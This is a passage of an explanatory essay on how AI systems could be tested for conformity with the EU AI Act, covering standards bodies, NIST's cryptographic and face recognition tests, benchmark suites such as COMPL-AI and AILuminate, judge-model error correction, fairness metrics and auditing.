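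The passage on medical devices explains why many assessors prefer to examine procedures. Under the EU's old directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to have a full quality system. They reasoned that because "it is impossible to test software exhaustively", the only way to ensure safety was to check that the company used state-of-the-art processes to develop and monitor the software. The present medical device law no longer requires a full quality system, but CEN-CENELEC knew of no maker of software devices that had chosen a route without one.

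The premise is true, and it is a reason not to rely on product tests alone. It does not show that testing a well-chosen sample is worthless, or that a good process guarantees a good product.

A European standard on AI conformity assessment is also in preparation. Tantar describes it as a framework of procedures for both internal control and assessment by a notified body, which will help providers combine the AI Act with the laws of their own sector. People could also use it to "evaluate, test and assess" AI systems. Tantar mentions no particular test or pass mark.

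### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards organisations miss their deadline, or deliver standards that do not fulfil the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable harmonised standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

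The Commission could in principle put a test and a pass mark into a common specification without the consensus of national standards bodies that a European standard requires. But in its February reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications, although it was worried about the delays. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help providers but carries no presumption of conformity. The Commission promised to reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

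### Fixing a test in a document that takes years to change

A committee that wanted to prescribe a test would have to consider how long the test would stay useful. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request to citation, and standards are then "revised every 5 years", according to Tantar's slides.

AI benchmarks can become outdated much faster than that. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the test of the same name, which covers reasoning across many disciplines, the best score was 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for a model that could use tools. If the pass mark had been 50%, every system would have failed in early 2025, and the best would have passed easily less than two years later. Tool use may account for part of the rise, but that is also a difficulty,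 because anyone writing a standard in 2025 would have had to decide whether to allow it.

This example applies only partly to safety requirements. Humanity's Last Exam measures ability, and a test that everyone passes is no longer useful for ranking abilities. But a safety test remains useful even when every current product passes it. If every recruitment program on the market gives the same score to CVs that differ only in the name, a test for this can still catch the next program that fails. The content of such a test does become dated: the names, the style of the CVs, and the tricks that applicants use to fool the software.

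One reply is that a standard can fix the method and let testers renew the items. For the paired CVs, the standard could fix the number of pairs and the pass mark, and require CVs written in the past year and names drawn at random from current population registers. Testers could then replace every CV annually without an amendment to the standard.

There is also a legal reason to keep the items out of the text. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that this applies once it has cited a standard. The developers whose systems are being tested could then read any test items printed in it.

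The reply seems right to me as far as the items go, but it leaves work for somebody.

Someone has to write the new items each year, keep them secret and check that they are as hard as last year's. Otherwise a firm could fail with a program that would have passed the previous year's test. The Commission's demand for reproducible tests makes that check more important. Even with new items, the committee still has to agree on the pass mark, which remains in the standard.

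### Who writes the standards

Setting a limit of, say, 20 mismatched pairs of CVs in 2,000 partly means deciding how much unequal treatment applicants should have to accept. Some critics doubt that a standard can settle questions of fundamental rights at all. Others object to who writes the standards and how they are written.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated work on the standards. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the minutes made public, and consultants to disclose their clients. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in the letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

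The Commission replied that standards need technical expertise from industry, which is also their main user. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the committee's makeup and the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The "independents" could also include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know about.

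Civil society groups take part in the committee's work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, small firms and children's rights groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and receives EU funding, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. But large companies can more easily pay someone to attend for years, and the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for civil society organisations to take part.

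Outsiders cannot easily check who argued for what, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that take part. When participants use information that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Seven Commission officials observe the committee, but they cannot vote and do not draft.

Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho still suggested several ways for the Commission to be more open, and published this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development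 of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not control the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC. Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. Parliament would be judging a finished text, without public minutes recording why the committee chose one pass mark over another.

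## How a standardised test is built and run by an outside tester

Test writers make several choices besides the pass mark that can change the verdict just as much. These choices are easy to see in tests of software that marks school essays, one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

### The parts of a test

Each item in such a test is an essay. The expected result is the mark experienced teachers gave it, say 14 out of 20. A decision rule sets which of the software's answers count as correct, which might be only 14 or anything from 13 to 15. The metric combines these results into one number, such as the share of essays the software marked correctly. The pass mark is the value that number must reach.

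Suppose the pass mark is 95%, and the software agrees exactly with the teachers on 71 essays in 100 and comes within one point on 96. It fails if only exact agreement counts and passes if a one-point difference is allowed. The choice of metric also matters. If pupils writing in their second language wrote all four badly marked essays, the overall share would not show this, but a separate figure for those pupils would.

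The tester must also record exactly what they examined, including the software version, its settings and the computer it ran on. Some providers update their software every week, so without this record a school cannot tell whether a result applies to the version on sale. A second tester who gets a different result also cannot find out why.

### Cryptographic software, where every question has one right answer

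The clearest working model of standardised testing comes from outside AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian government set up a programme in 1995 to check whether products implement approved cryptographic algorithms correctly. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes the current system, in which a NIST server and the product exchange messages under the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP). The developers of BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, say that testers previously emailed each other zip files of test vectors, and that hardly any two files had the same format.

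A hash function, for example, turns a message into a short string of fixed length, which people can use to check that nobody has altered a file. The published standard determines every bit of that string. Under the SHA-256 standard, the empty message always produces a string that begins with e3b0c442, so a product that returns anything else is wrong.

A test session runs like this:

1. The product registers what it can do, for example SHA-256 on messages of 0 to 65,535 bits.
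2. The server generates test vectors to match and sends them in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each has a case number, a length and a message.
3. The product computes the hash of each message and returns it under the same case number.
4. The server checks the answers and returns a verdict on each case and on the whole set.
5. If every set passes, the laboratory asks NIST to certify the result, which links it to a named product and operating environment.

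*ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) sets out three types of test for hash functions. The functional tests use random messages of various lengths to check the ordinary steps, such as cutting a message into blocks and padding the last one.

In the "Monte Carlo" test, the product hashes a starting message, builds the next message partly from the result, and continues for 1,000 rounds. It then reports the latest hash and starts again from there, 100 times in all. The server compares only 100 values, but they depend on a chain of 100,000 computations, and an error in any of them would almost certainly make every later value wrong.

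The optional large data test uses a message of several gigabytes because some programs store message lengths in variables too small to hold the length of such a message. Sending the whole message would be impractical, so the server sends a fragment, which the product repeats until it reaches the full length.

Fussell (2024) explains in *ACVP Protocol* that a set fails if even one case in it fails. After fixing the fault, the developer has to process the entire set again. Nobody can reuse an old set to obtain a new certificate.

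Anyone can ask for free access to NIST's demonstration server. Only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to certificates, and NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS* adds that they must first complete a full validation of each algorithm on the demonstration server. A new laboratory needs about two to four months to get access to the certificate server, mostly because accreditation requires an on-site audit.

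The audit matters because NIST receives only the answers, not the product, and a dishonest developer could produce correct answers with somebody else's software. NIST presumably relies on the laboratory to make sure that the answers come from the product named on the certificate.

The method works so well because a computer can calculate the right answer to any question it makes up, which it cannot do for essays. The server can therefore generate fresh items for every session and check each answer by simple comparison, without expert markers or arguments about whether 99% would be good enough.

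Even so, each certificate has a limited scope. The hash tests do not cover shortened hashes, which some applications use. A product also needs a separate validation of its whole cryptographic module under FIPS 140, a US standard that requires more than correct algorithms.

### Face recognition, where the tester runs the software

A face verification program compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. The photographs either show the same person or do not, but no formula can determine which, so NIST needs large collections of photographs of people whose identities it knows. No program gets every pair right, so the test result is a set of error rates.

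NIST has long run such a test, which many documents still call the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the part dealing with identity is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), with the same submission procedures. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the track for comparing pairs of face images, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

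Developers send their software to NIST as compiled code, which NIST can run without seeing the source code, together with configuration files. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the interface the code must implement, down to the names of the functions. One function starts the software, and another turns one or more photographs of a person into a template, the developer's own numerical summary of the face. A third compares two templates and returns the score. NIST stores the templates and passes them back to the software without needing to know what the numbers in them mean.

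The interface also prevents some ways of gaming the test. If the software finds no face in a photograph, it must still return a template, and the comparison function must accept it, so a developer can't improve its results by skipping blurred photographs. The median time to create a template from a standard-sized image may be at most 1.5 seconds on one processor core, so a developer can't do well with software too slow for an airport gate. File names include a number that increases with each submission, and NIST publishes results under that number.

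*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out further rules. NIST first runs the software on a few validation images, only to confirm that it produces the same output as on the developer's machine. NIST keeps the test images, provides no training images and forbids the software to adapt to the images it receives, because customers normally use such software as shipped. The software may not contact any server, and a developer that breaks this rule can lose all its test reports. In 2019 NIST let developers submit once every four months, partly to limit how fast they could tune their software to the test. Neurotechnology, a participating developer, now gives the interval as three months.

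*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) defines the two error rates that NIST reports. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below the threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that score at or above it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so either figure means little without the other. For example, Biometric Update reported that Iris ID's software, with the threshold set to give one false match in a million, had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 on border photographs, which means it rejects about one genuine traveller in 93.

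NIST also breaks the results down by group. For false matches, its *FRTE Demographics* describes 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST compares photographs of different people from the same group, which is harder than comparing random strangers. It sets one threshold for everyone, at an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, and reports how many times higher the rate is in the worst group than in the best.

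The differences can be large. Grother's slides give one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. It mistook one man born in Poland for another about once in 24,000 comparisons, and one man born in Ghana for another about once in 1,550. A security manager who knew only the overall rate would not see this difference.

NIST does not set a pass mark. Grother's slides describe the benchmarks as measuring absolute and relative performance, and explicitly not as certification. The system's owner chooses the threshold and decides which error rates are acceptable. A notified body using such a test would have to set its own pass mark.

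### A test script for face verification

The following script shows what that could look like. The system being tested opens an office door if the face at the camera matches the photograph on file. Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a provider would normally run such a test voluntarily. Parts of the design come from NIST, but the numbers are invented.

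The tester needs two photographs of each of 50,000 people, 1,000 from each of NIST's 50 groups. One photograph is a portrait like those on file, and the other comes from a door camera at least a month later. The developer has seen none of these photographs. Within each group, the tester compares every portrait with every door photograph, which gives 1,000 genuine pairs and 999,000 impostor pairs.

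The groups are deliberately equal in size, because an overall error rate from an unequal collection mostly describes the largest groups. In a 2019 analysis of police photographs, for example, NIST had 1,954,864 genuine pairs for Black men but only 10,995 for Asian women.

The tester then follows these steps:

1. Write down the software's version number and checksum (a hash of the file), the threshold the provider ships, the operating system and the processor.
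2. Run 100 sample photographs and confirm that the output is identical to what the provider obtained. If it is not, stop.
3. Disconnect the computer from the network.
4. Create a template from each of the 100,000 photographs.
5. Compare all 50 million pairs and save every score.
6. Count a pair as a match if its score equals or exceeds the threshold. Treat any pair with a missing score as a non-match.
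7. Calculate both error rates overall and for each group.
8. Create new templates for 1,000 of the photographs, chosen at random, and repeat the comparisons between them. If any score differs, report the test as not repeatable and give no verdict.

The system passes if it meets all four limits:

| Error | Overall limit | Limit in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the right person | 1% (500 of 50,000 pairs) | 2% (20 of 1,000 pairs) |
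| Accepting the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 (4,995 of 49.95 million pairs) | 3 in 10,000 (299 of 999,000 pairs) |

Suppose the system accepts the wrong person 2,600 times, about half the overall limit, but 410 of those errors involve women over 65 born in East Asia. The system fails, because the limit for any group is 299. The provider can't change the result by raising the threshold afterwards, since step 1 fixed it. The provider would have to ship the system with a higher threshold and take the test again, and the system might then reject too many of the right people.

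The computing costs little. At the maximum times NIST allows, one processor core would need about 42 hours to create the templates and less than an hour and a half to compare them. Collecting photographs of 50,000 consenting people, spread evenly over 50 groups, would cost much more. Statistical analysis is needed to determine whether 1,000 people per group is enough.

### Language models and the problem of judging answers

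A tester can't grade a chatbot's answers just by comparing them with an expected string. A question such as how to get rid of a wasps' nest has thousands of acceptable answers, and some dangerous answers differ from a good one by a single word.

One solution is to ask only questions that a program can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. COMPL-AI, a suite from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, originally relied heavily on existing benchmarks. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the AI Act's legal requirements into technical ones and attaches benchmarks to them. To test robustness, for example, the first version included yes-or-no questions that had been reworded slightly, often in a way that reversed the correct answer.

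That version had about 27 benchmarks, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), and its developers ran them on 12 language models, none of which complied fully. Those models are long out of date, but the gaps in the mapping still show that a high score in such a suite can only concern the parts of the law for which someone has found a test. The suite had no technical requirement for human agency, and therefore no benchmark for it. INSAIT acknowledged that copyright and user privacy were difficult to benchmark.

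The suite also tests language models in general, whereas Article 9 of the Act concerns a system's intended purpose. A recruitment program could use a model that scores very well on the suite and still sort CVs badly.

The current version, COMPL-AI v2, covers six principles and runs on Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its developers replaced benchmarks that had become too easy or whose items had probably leaked into training data. The suite is open source, so anyone can rerun it, and model developers can read it too.

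The suite's developers also changed how it marks some multiple-choice questions. A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to each possible next piece of text. In the first version, the tester could read the logits for A, B, C and D and take the highest as the answer. In v2, the model writes out its answer. A model that would refuse to answer, or would reason its way to a different choice, can therefore get a different mark on the same question. The developers warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

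Multiple-choice questions can't show what a chatbot will write when somebody asks it for help with a crime. To find out, a tester has to let the chatbot write freely and then have someone judge the answers. Human judges need a written guide with examples, and at least two of them should mark the same sample of answers to show how often they disagree. Human judging is slow and expensive when there are tens of thousands of answers, and some of the material is unpleasant to read. Many testers therefore use another language model as the judge.

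AILuminate is a standardised test built and run by an outside tester, MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs benchmarks of computing speed. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) present it as an industry standard for assessing the risk of AI products. Version 1.0 covers twelve categories of hazard (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). It launched with more than 24,000 prompts, and developers could not see in advance the ones that determined their official grade.

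Each test in version 1.0 consists of one prompt and one answer. MLCommons therefore left out hazards that emerge only over a longer exchange or repeated use, and it counts bias among them. The version supported English first, with other languages to follow. MLCommons judged the answers with a combination of several openly available safety evaluator models, which it fine-tuned (trained further) for this task.

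AILuminate gives a system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades are relative. "Good" means that the system gives unacceptable answers about as often as a reference based on small open models, and "Very Good" means less than half as often. The grades make it quick to compare products, but a rule that required "at least Good" would tie the limit to the behaviour of a few other models.

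According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. AILuminate now has a separate jailbreak benchmark covering both text and images, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also describes work on agents and on further languages and media. A grade therefore needs to be reported with the name of its benchmark.

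With Singapore's AI Verify, a company runs the tests itself on its own model and test data, so there is no common set of test items. The government launched AI Verify in 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation has since released the toolkit as open source. For conventional models, such as those that predict a category or a number, the software measures fairness and robustness and analyses which inputs influenced the output. A checklist covers the company's procedures. A companion tool for language models, Project Moonshot, offers ready-made benchmarks, helps testers attack a model with prompts, and can use another model to judge the responses. AI Verify produces a report but sets no general pass mark.

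When a model judges the answers, its mistakes affect the score. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a chatbot gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000, the judge catches 18 of them and also flags about 10 of the 980 harmless answers, so the report shows about 28. A chatbot that gives no harmful answers would still be reported as giving about 10, and would fail if the limit for passing were 5 in 1,000.

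The tester can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. If *m* is the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags, and *r* the share it reports as harmful, then

true share = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89 gives 0.02, the correct 20 in 1,000. But the correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every chatbot. A judge that tends to miss harm in long, polite answers will make chatbots that write them look safer than they are, and a correction based on other chatbots won't fix that. The tester should therefore check a new sample for each system, which brings back some of the work that the automatic judge was meant to avoid.

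### Fixed, rotating and generated items

Test writers also have to decide where the items come from and how long to keep them.

| Items | Example | Comparing results over time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and public | The open benchmarks in COMPL-AI | Easy, as long as the marking stays the same | Developers can train on them |
| Fixed and held out | NIST's face photographs | Easy | Outsiders cannot check the items for errors |
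| Rotating | CVs that a tester replaces every year | Only if the new items are as hard as the old | Someone must keep writing and calibrating them |
| Generated for each test | ACVP's test vectors | Easy if the generator stays the same | A program must know the right answer |

Real suites combine these methods. NIST, for example, withholds its photographs but adds new collections over time. According to Grother and colleagues, it then runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on the new collection, but not normally the older ones. An old algorithm that is still on sale may therefore have no result on the latest photographs.

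A tester who replaces test items each year can keep some of the old ones so that results can be compared across years. If this year's recruitment programs do as well as last year's on the 500 CVs that both tests share, but worse on the 1,500 new ones, the new CVs are probably harder. This works only if the shared items stay secret.

Generated items are useful for testing AI when the tester can state a property that the system's outputs must have, even without knowing the right answer. For example, a program can generate any number of paired CVs that differ only in the name, or slightly darken photographs to test an image classifier. The tester should save the random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices, so that someone else can recreate the same items.

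A program that gives every applicant the same score passes the name test perfectly, so the tester still needs a person to supply some items with known answers.

### What the test interface must expose

A face recognition library installed on NIST's own computer stays the same until someone replaces it. Many AI systems, however, run on the provider's servers, and the tester reaches them over the internet. The provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it at any time, and the outputs may shift without any visible sign.

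For someone else to be able to repeat the result, the interface has to let the tester record or control at least the following:

- the exact version of the model and of the software around it, with a guarantee that the provider won't change either during the test
- the complete input, including any instructions the provider adds before the user's text
- the settings that affect the output, such as the decision threshold, the maximum length and the degree of randomness
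- any tools, databases or websites that the system can consult, and their contents at the time
- whether the system remembers earlier items, and a way to reset it
- the complete raw output, including error messages, refusals and missing answers
- whether a filter blocked or altered an answer on its way to the user

The tester also has to report the suite's version, the decision rule and, where a model judges the answers, the judge's version and instructions. A result page from NIST's iris recognition test illustrates the level of detail. NIST states which data set it used, how many people were in the database (500,000) and how it enrolled them, and gives a margin of error next to the main error rates.

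Language models pose a further problem because they usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero helps but does not always produce identical answers, since small rounding differences on busy servers can change which word the model picks. A tester can run each item several times and report how much the results vary. The decision rule must then specify whether one bad answer in five counts as a failure, as it probably should for a chatbot that gives medical advice to thousands of people a day.

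The tester can do everything in this list without seeing the training data or the model's parameters. However, *Future Conformity Assessments for AI Safety and Security* (Valero, 2024), a set of slides from the testing company DEKRA, lists access to both the model and its data as a requirement for testing AI systems. NIST runs its face recognition test without either, which suggests that the requirement is too strong if the aim is only to measure error rates. The requirement makes more sense if the tester also has to explain the errors, as a notified body must when it refuses a certificate because of poor training data.

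Wider access also creates a security risk. Fussell warns that an attacker who gets into the ACVP interface of a product in use could probe it for weaknesses, and therefore requires that only authorised users can reach it. The same risk would apply to an interface that exposes a chatbot's hidden instructions and filters, so a provider has good reason to open it only to named testers and to close it when they finish.

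## Three views of what a passed test suite is worth

Informed people disagree about what an employer should conclude when the Ghent firm's recruitment program passes a well-made shared suite. Advocates of shared tests think the pass is the best evidence the employer can get. Sceptics think it doesn't settle most of what matters to the applicants. Advocates of auditing would rather examine the firm and monitor the program after the sale, with tests as supporting evidence. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification, and some of the best objections to shared tests come from people who build them.

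### The case for shared tests

A laboratory checks a kitchen scale by putting a known weight on it and reading the display, regardless of how carefully the manufacturer designed it. Metrology institutes, which maintain a country's measurement standards, would like to check AI in much the same way. Germany's institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), already evaluates software that analyses industrial measurements. According to Photonics BW's *KI in der Medizin läuft sich warm*, Maik Liebl's team there has tried out a system for evaluating medical AI on public heart MRI images that come with medical experts' assessments. The team's next step is a "golden dataset", the counterpart of the known weight. In *Digital Testing Platform for Artificial Intelligence*, Liebl, Hutzschenreuter and colleagues (2023) cite a European cancer consortium that demands independent tests in addition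 to developers' own.

MLCommons argues for measurement by contrasting AI with bridges. An engineer can approve the design of a bridge and be almost certain that it will hold, because the bridge does not change each time a car crosses it. A language model's answers vary, so somebody has to keep measuring what it does under varied conditions. Ghosh and colleagues add that nobody can readily inspect the inner workings of these systems. When MLCommons (2026) announced a new assurance programme, it used the argument to criticise management standards, saying that ISO/IEC 42001 sets procedures for companies but does not specify the metrics that would show whether a model stays within acceptable risk.

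Shared tests also let people compare products. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) gives standard tools and metrics their own layer so that assessors can reproduce and compare results. Participants in a testing pilot in Singapore wanted the same thing, which AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* summarizes as "same system, two testers = same outcome".

Shared test suites can also reduce costs. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that many people see benchmarks as cheap and quick, and providers may run them regularly during development. The Ghent firm could never write and calibrate thousands of test items by itself, but it could afford to run someone else's. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation, an industry coalition whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens. The coalition hopes to save more by letting companies reuse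 evidence. Under the approach planned in its press release, if a language model's developer shows that the model meets a relevant specification, a firm that builds on the model could rely on that result and test only what it has added. One member, the testing company Nemko Digital, cautions that meeting the specifications is a technical result and confers no legal status.

Advocates also argue that shared tests are harder to manipulate than a provider's own. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's prompts secret and, as Ghosh and colleagues describe, sets rules for developers. They must not study the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse questions on just those topics. The system they advertise must have the same weights, hidden instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. A developer that breaks the rules can face a public correction or a permanent ban.

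MLCommons also points to crash tests. Over several decades of ratings under the New Car Assessment Program, the share of cars with five stars in one large market rose from almost zero to more than 86%. This suggests that manufacturers will build for a test that buyers care about. Whether people are safer as a result depends on how closely the test crash resembles a crash on the road. The resemblance is fairly close for cars, but there is no agreement on how closely AI tests resemble real use.

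This position is hardest to reconcile with evidence from one of its own supporters, the AI Verify Foundation, which helped to develop AILuminate. In 2025 the foundation matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It asked for technical tests and ruled out work that only checked procedures. According to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, to test for general problems such as toxic content, leaked data or insecure code. Accuracy was among the organisations' main worries, but no standard benchmark can show whether a chatbot answers correctly from one company's internal documents.

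One of the applications in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* summarised medical reports for a hospital. The paper explains that a standard measure of summary quality may give every key claim the same weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report that gets the number of polyps wrong could then score well and still be useless to the doctor.

Advocates can answer that this is a reason to write more specific suites. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide from the Singapore authority behind the foundation, calls for them. Thousands of employers sort CVs, so one suite for that task could serve them all. But writing such a suite would take work. In the pilot, 13 of the 17 participants said finding the right test data was a major challenge.

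### The case that a pass shows little

Sceptics start from the people affected. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can separate an algorithm from the context in which people use it. One of their examples is a welfare system in Rotterdam that frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters. The harm such a label does depends on what officials do next, which a tester cannot learn from the system's inputs and outputs alone.

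Suppose two employers buy the recruitment program, which passed the suite even though it scores applicants over 55 an average of one point in a hundred too low. The error will make little difference to the first employer, which interviews ten of its twelve applicants. The second receives 4,000 applications and interviews the top ten. A single point may separate dozens of people on that list, so the same error could exclude most of the older candidates who would otherwise have been interviewed.

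Some people who build safety benchmarks share these doubts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those who worked in industry evaluated their own products through red teaming, user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often published benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, so they could say "oh, my product is okay". Another feared that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety, but also thought they could hold developers to account by a measure the developers had not shaped. With only five interviewees, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, the study can't show how common such views are. Their doubts still carry some weight, because benchmark developers have little reason to disparage their own field.

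Another objection is that setting the pass mark involves a value judgement. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that even technical safety standards contain value choices, such as how much risk is acceptable. They expected the real rule-making under the Act to happen in standards bodies, where consumer organisations lack the money to take part properly. They were writing about standards in general, and the draft's assessment rules have since changed, but their point applies equally to the pass mark of a shared suite. An employer who is told that a program passed may not know who decided how much unfairness was tolerable.

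The best reply to sceptics is that no single piece of evidence can provide what they ask of a test. Ghosh and colleagues state that no evaluation system can guarantee safety, and they list what AILuminate does not cover, including expert attackers who adapt to a particular model. Without a shared test, the employer would have to rely mostly on the provider's own figures. Benchmark builders can also study how their work might mislead people. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the developers of MLCommons' first safety benchmark listed the problems that could give people a false sense of safety, along with any fixes they had. That list grew into BenchRisk, a scheme for scoring benchmarks.

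Listing flaws does not fix them, however. In a questionnaire on version 1.0 of AILuminate, the remedies marked as not adopted include a prominent statement that the benchmark covers few of the possible inputs.

### Can a score settle a question of fundamental rights?

The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and many lawyers doubt that anyone can measure compliance with a right. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that fundamental rights are neither absolute nor quantifiable, and that whoever applies them must balance them against one another case by case.

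Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Using such a criterion can be lawful if the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means. Suppose the recruitment program favours applicants who can lift 25 kilograms and therefore shortlists fewer women. A removal firm may be able to justify that, but a call centre probably can't. A tester would measure the same gap between men and women in both cases, and couldn't tell from the gap alone which employer was breaking the law.

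There is also no agreed measure of fairness, and some of the common ones conflict mathematically. Take two groups of 100 applicants, with invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 10 | 4 |

The program shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it shortlists in each group are suitable, so by these two measures it treats the groups equally. But it shortlists 20% of the unsuitable applicants in group A (10 of 50) and only 5% in group B (4 of 80), so an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview. It also shortlists half of group A and a fifth of group B. The impact ratio, which divides the lower selection rate by the higher, is 0.4, where 1 would mean equal rates. One of the applications in the Singapore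 pilot screened job candidates, and its testers used impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined.

No cleverer program could equalise all of these figures. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *s* the share of suitable applicants whom the program shortlists, and *q* the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable. The suitable people on the shortlist make up *sp* of the group, so the unsuitable ones make up *sp*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Dividing by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives

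share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If *s* and *q* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the program shortlists no unsuitable applicants or no suitable ones. Except in those two cases, someone has to decide which inequality between the groups to accept.

A provider that chooses its own fairness measure can pick whichever one makes its program look fair, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". If a shared suite sets the measure, the people who write the suite decide what fairness means for every employer who relies on it, and the objection of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius applies again. None of the figures measure whether a rejected applicant could find out the reason or have a person review the decision.

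Ho-Dac (2023), a lawyer who volunteers on the French standards committee for AI, replies in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that a standard that left out rights would fail to support the Act, because the dangers of high-risk AI are to a large extent dangers to rights. Ho-Dac accepts that many people think rights belong to political institutions and have no place in technical standards, but thinks standards can protect rights at least in part and can teach engineers what rights require.

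Testing helps most with direct discrimination. In law, this occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation, whether or not anyone intended it. Testers can come close to that definition by comparing two CVs that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. If the program scores one of them much lower, a lawyer could use the result. Testers can also measure how a program treats older women in particular, although Meding reports that it remains open how far the EU's Court of Justice recognises discrimination at the intersection of two characteristics.

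The objection therefore holds against treating a pass as proof that a system respects rights. It is a much weaker reason not to measure, because a bad score can still reveal a probable violation.

### The case for auditing and monitoring

A test result describes one version of a system, but advocates of auditing want to know whether the company would notice and correct a fault in the next version. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read the draft AI Act as a plan for a Europe-wide system of auditing that begins before a system is sold and continues afterwards. They regard audits of organisations and audits of technical systems as complementary, because the Act's duties cover both what a company does and the properties of its product.

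CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), the UK government's guidance for its own departments, similarly describes testing as continuing from planning to monitoring. LNE, the French metrology and testing laboratory, offers a certificate for the processes a provider uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain its AI systems. PTB, by contrast, is assembling a reference standard for testing AI systems.

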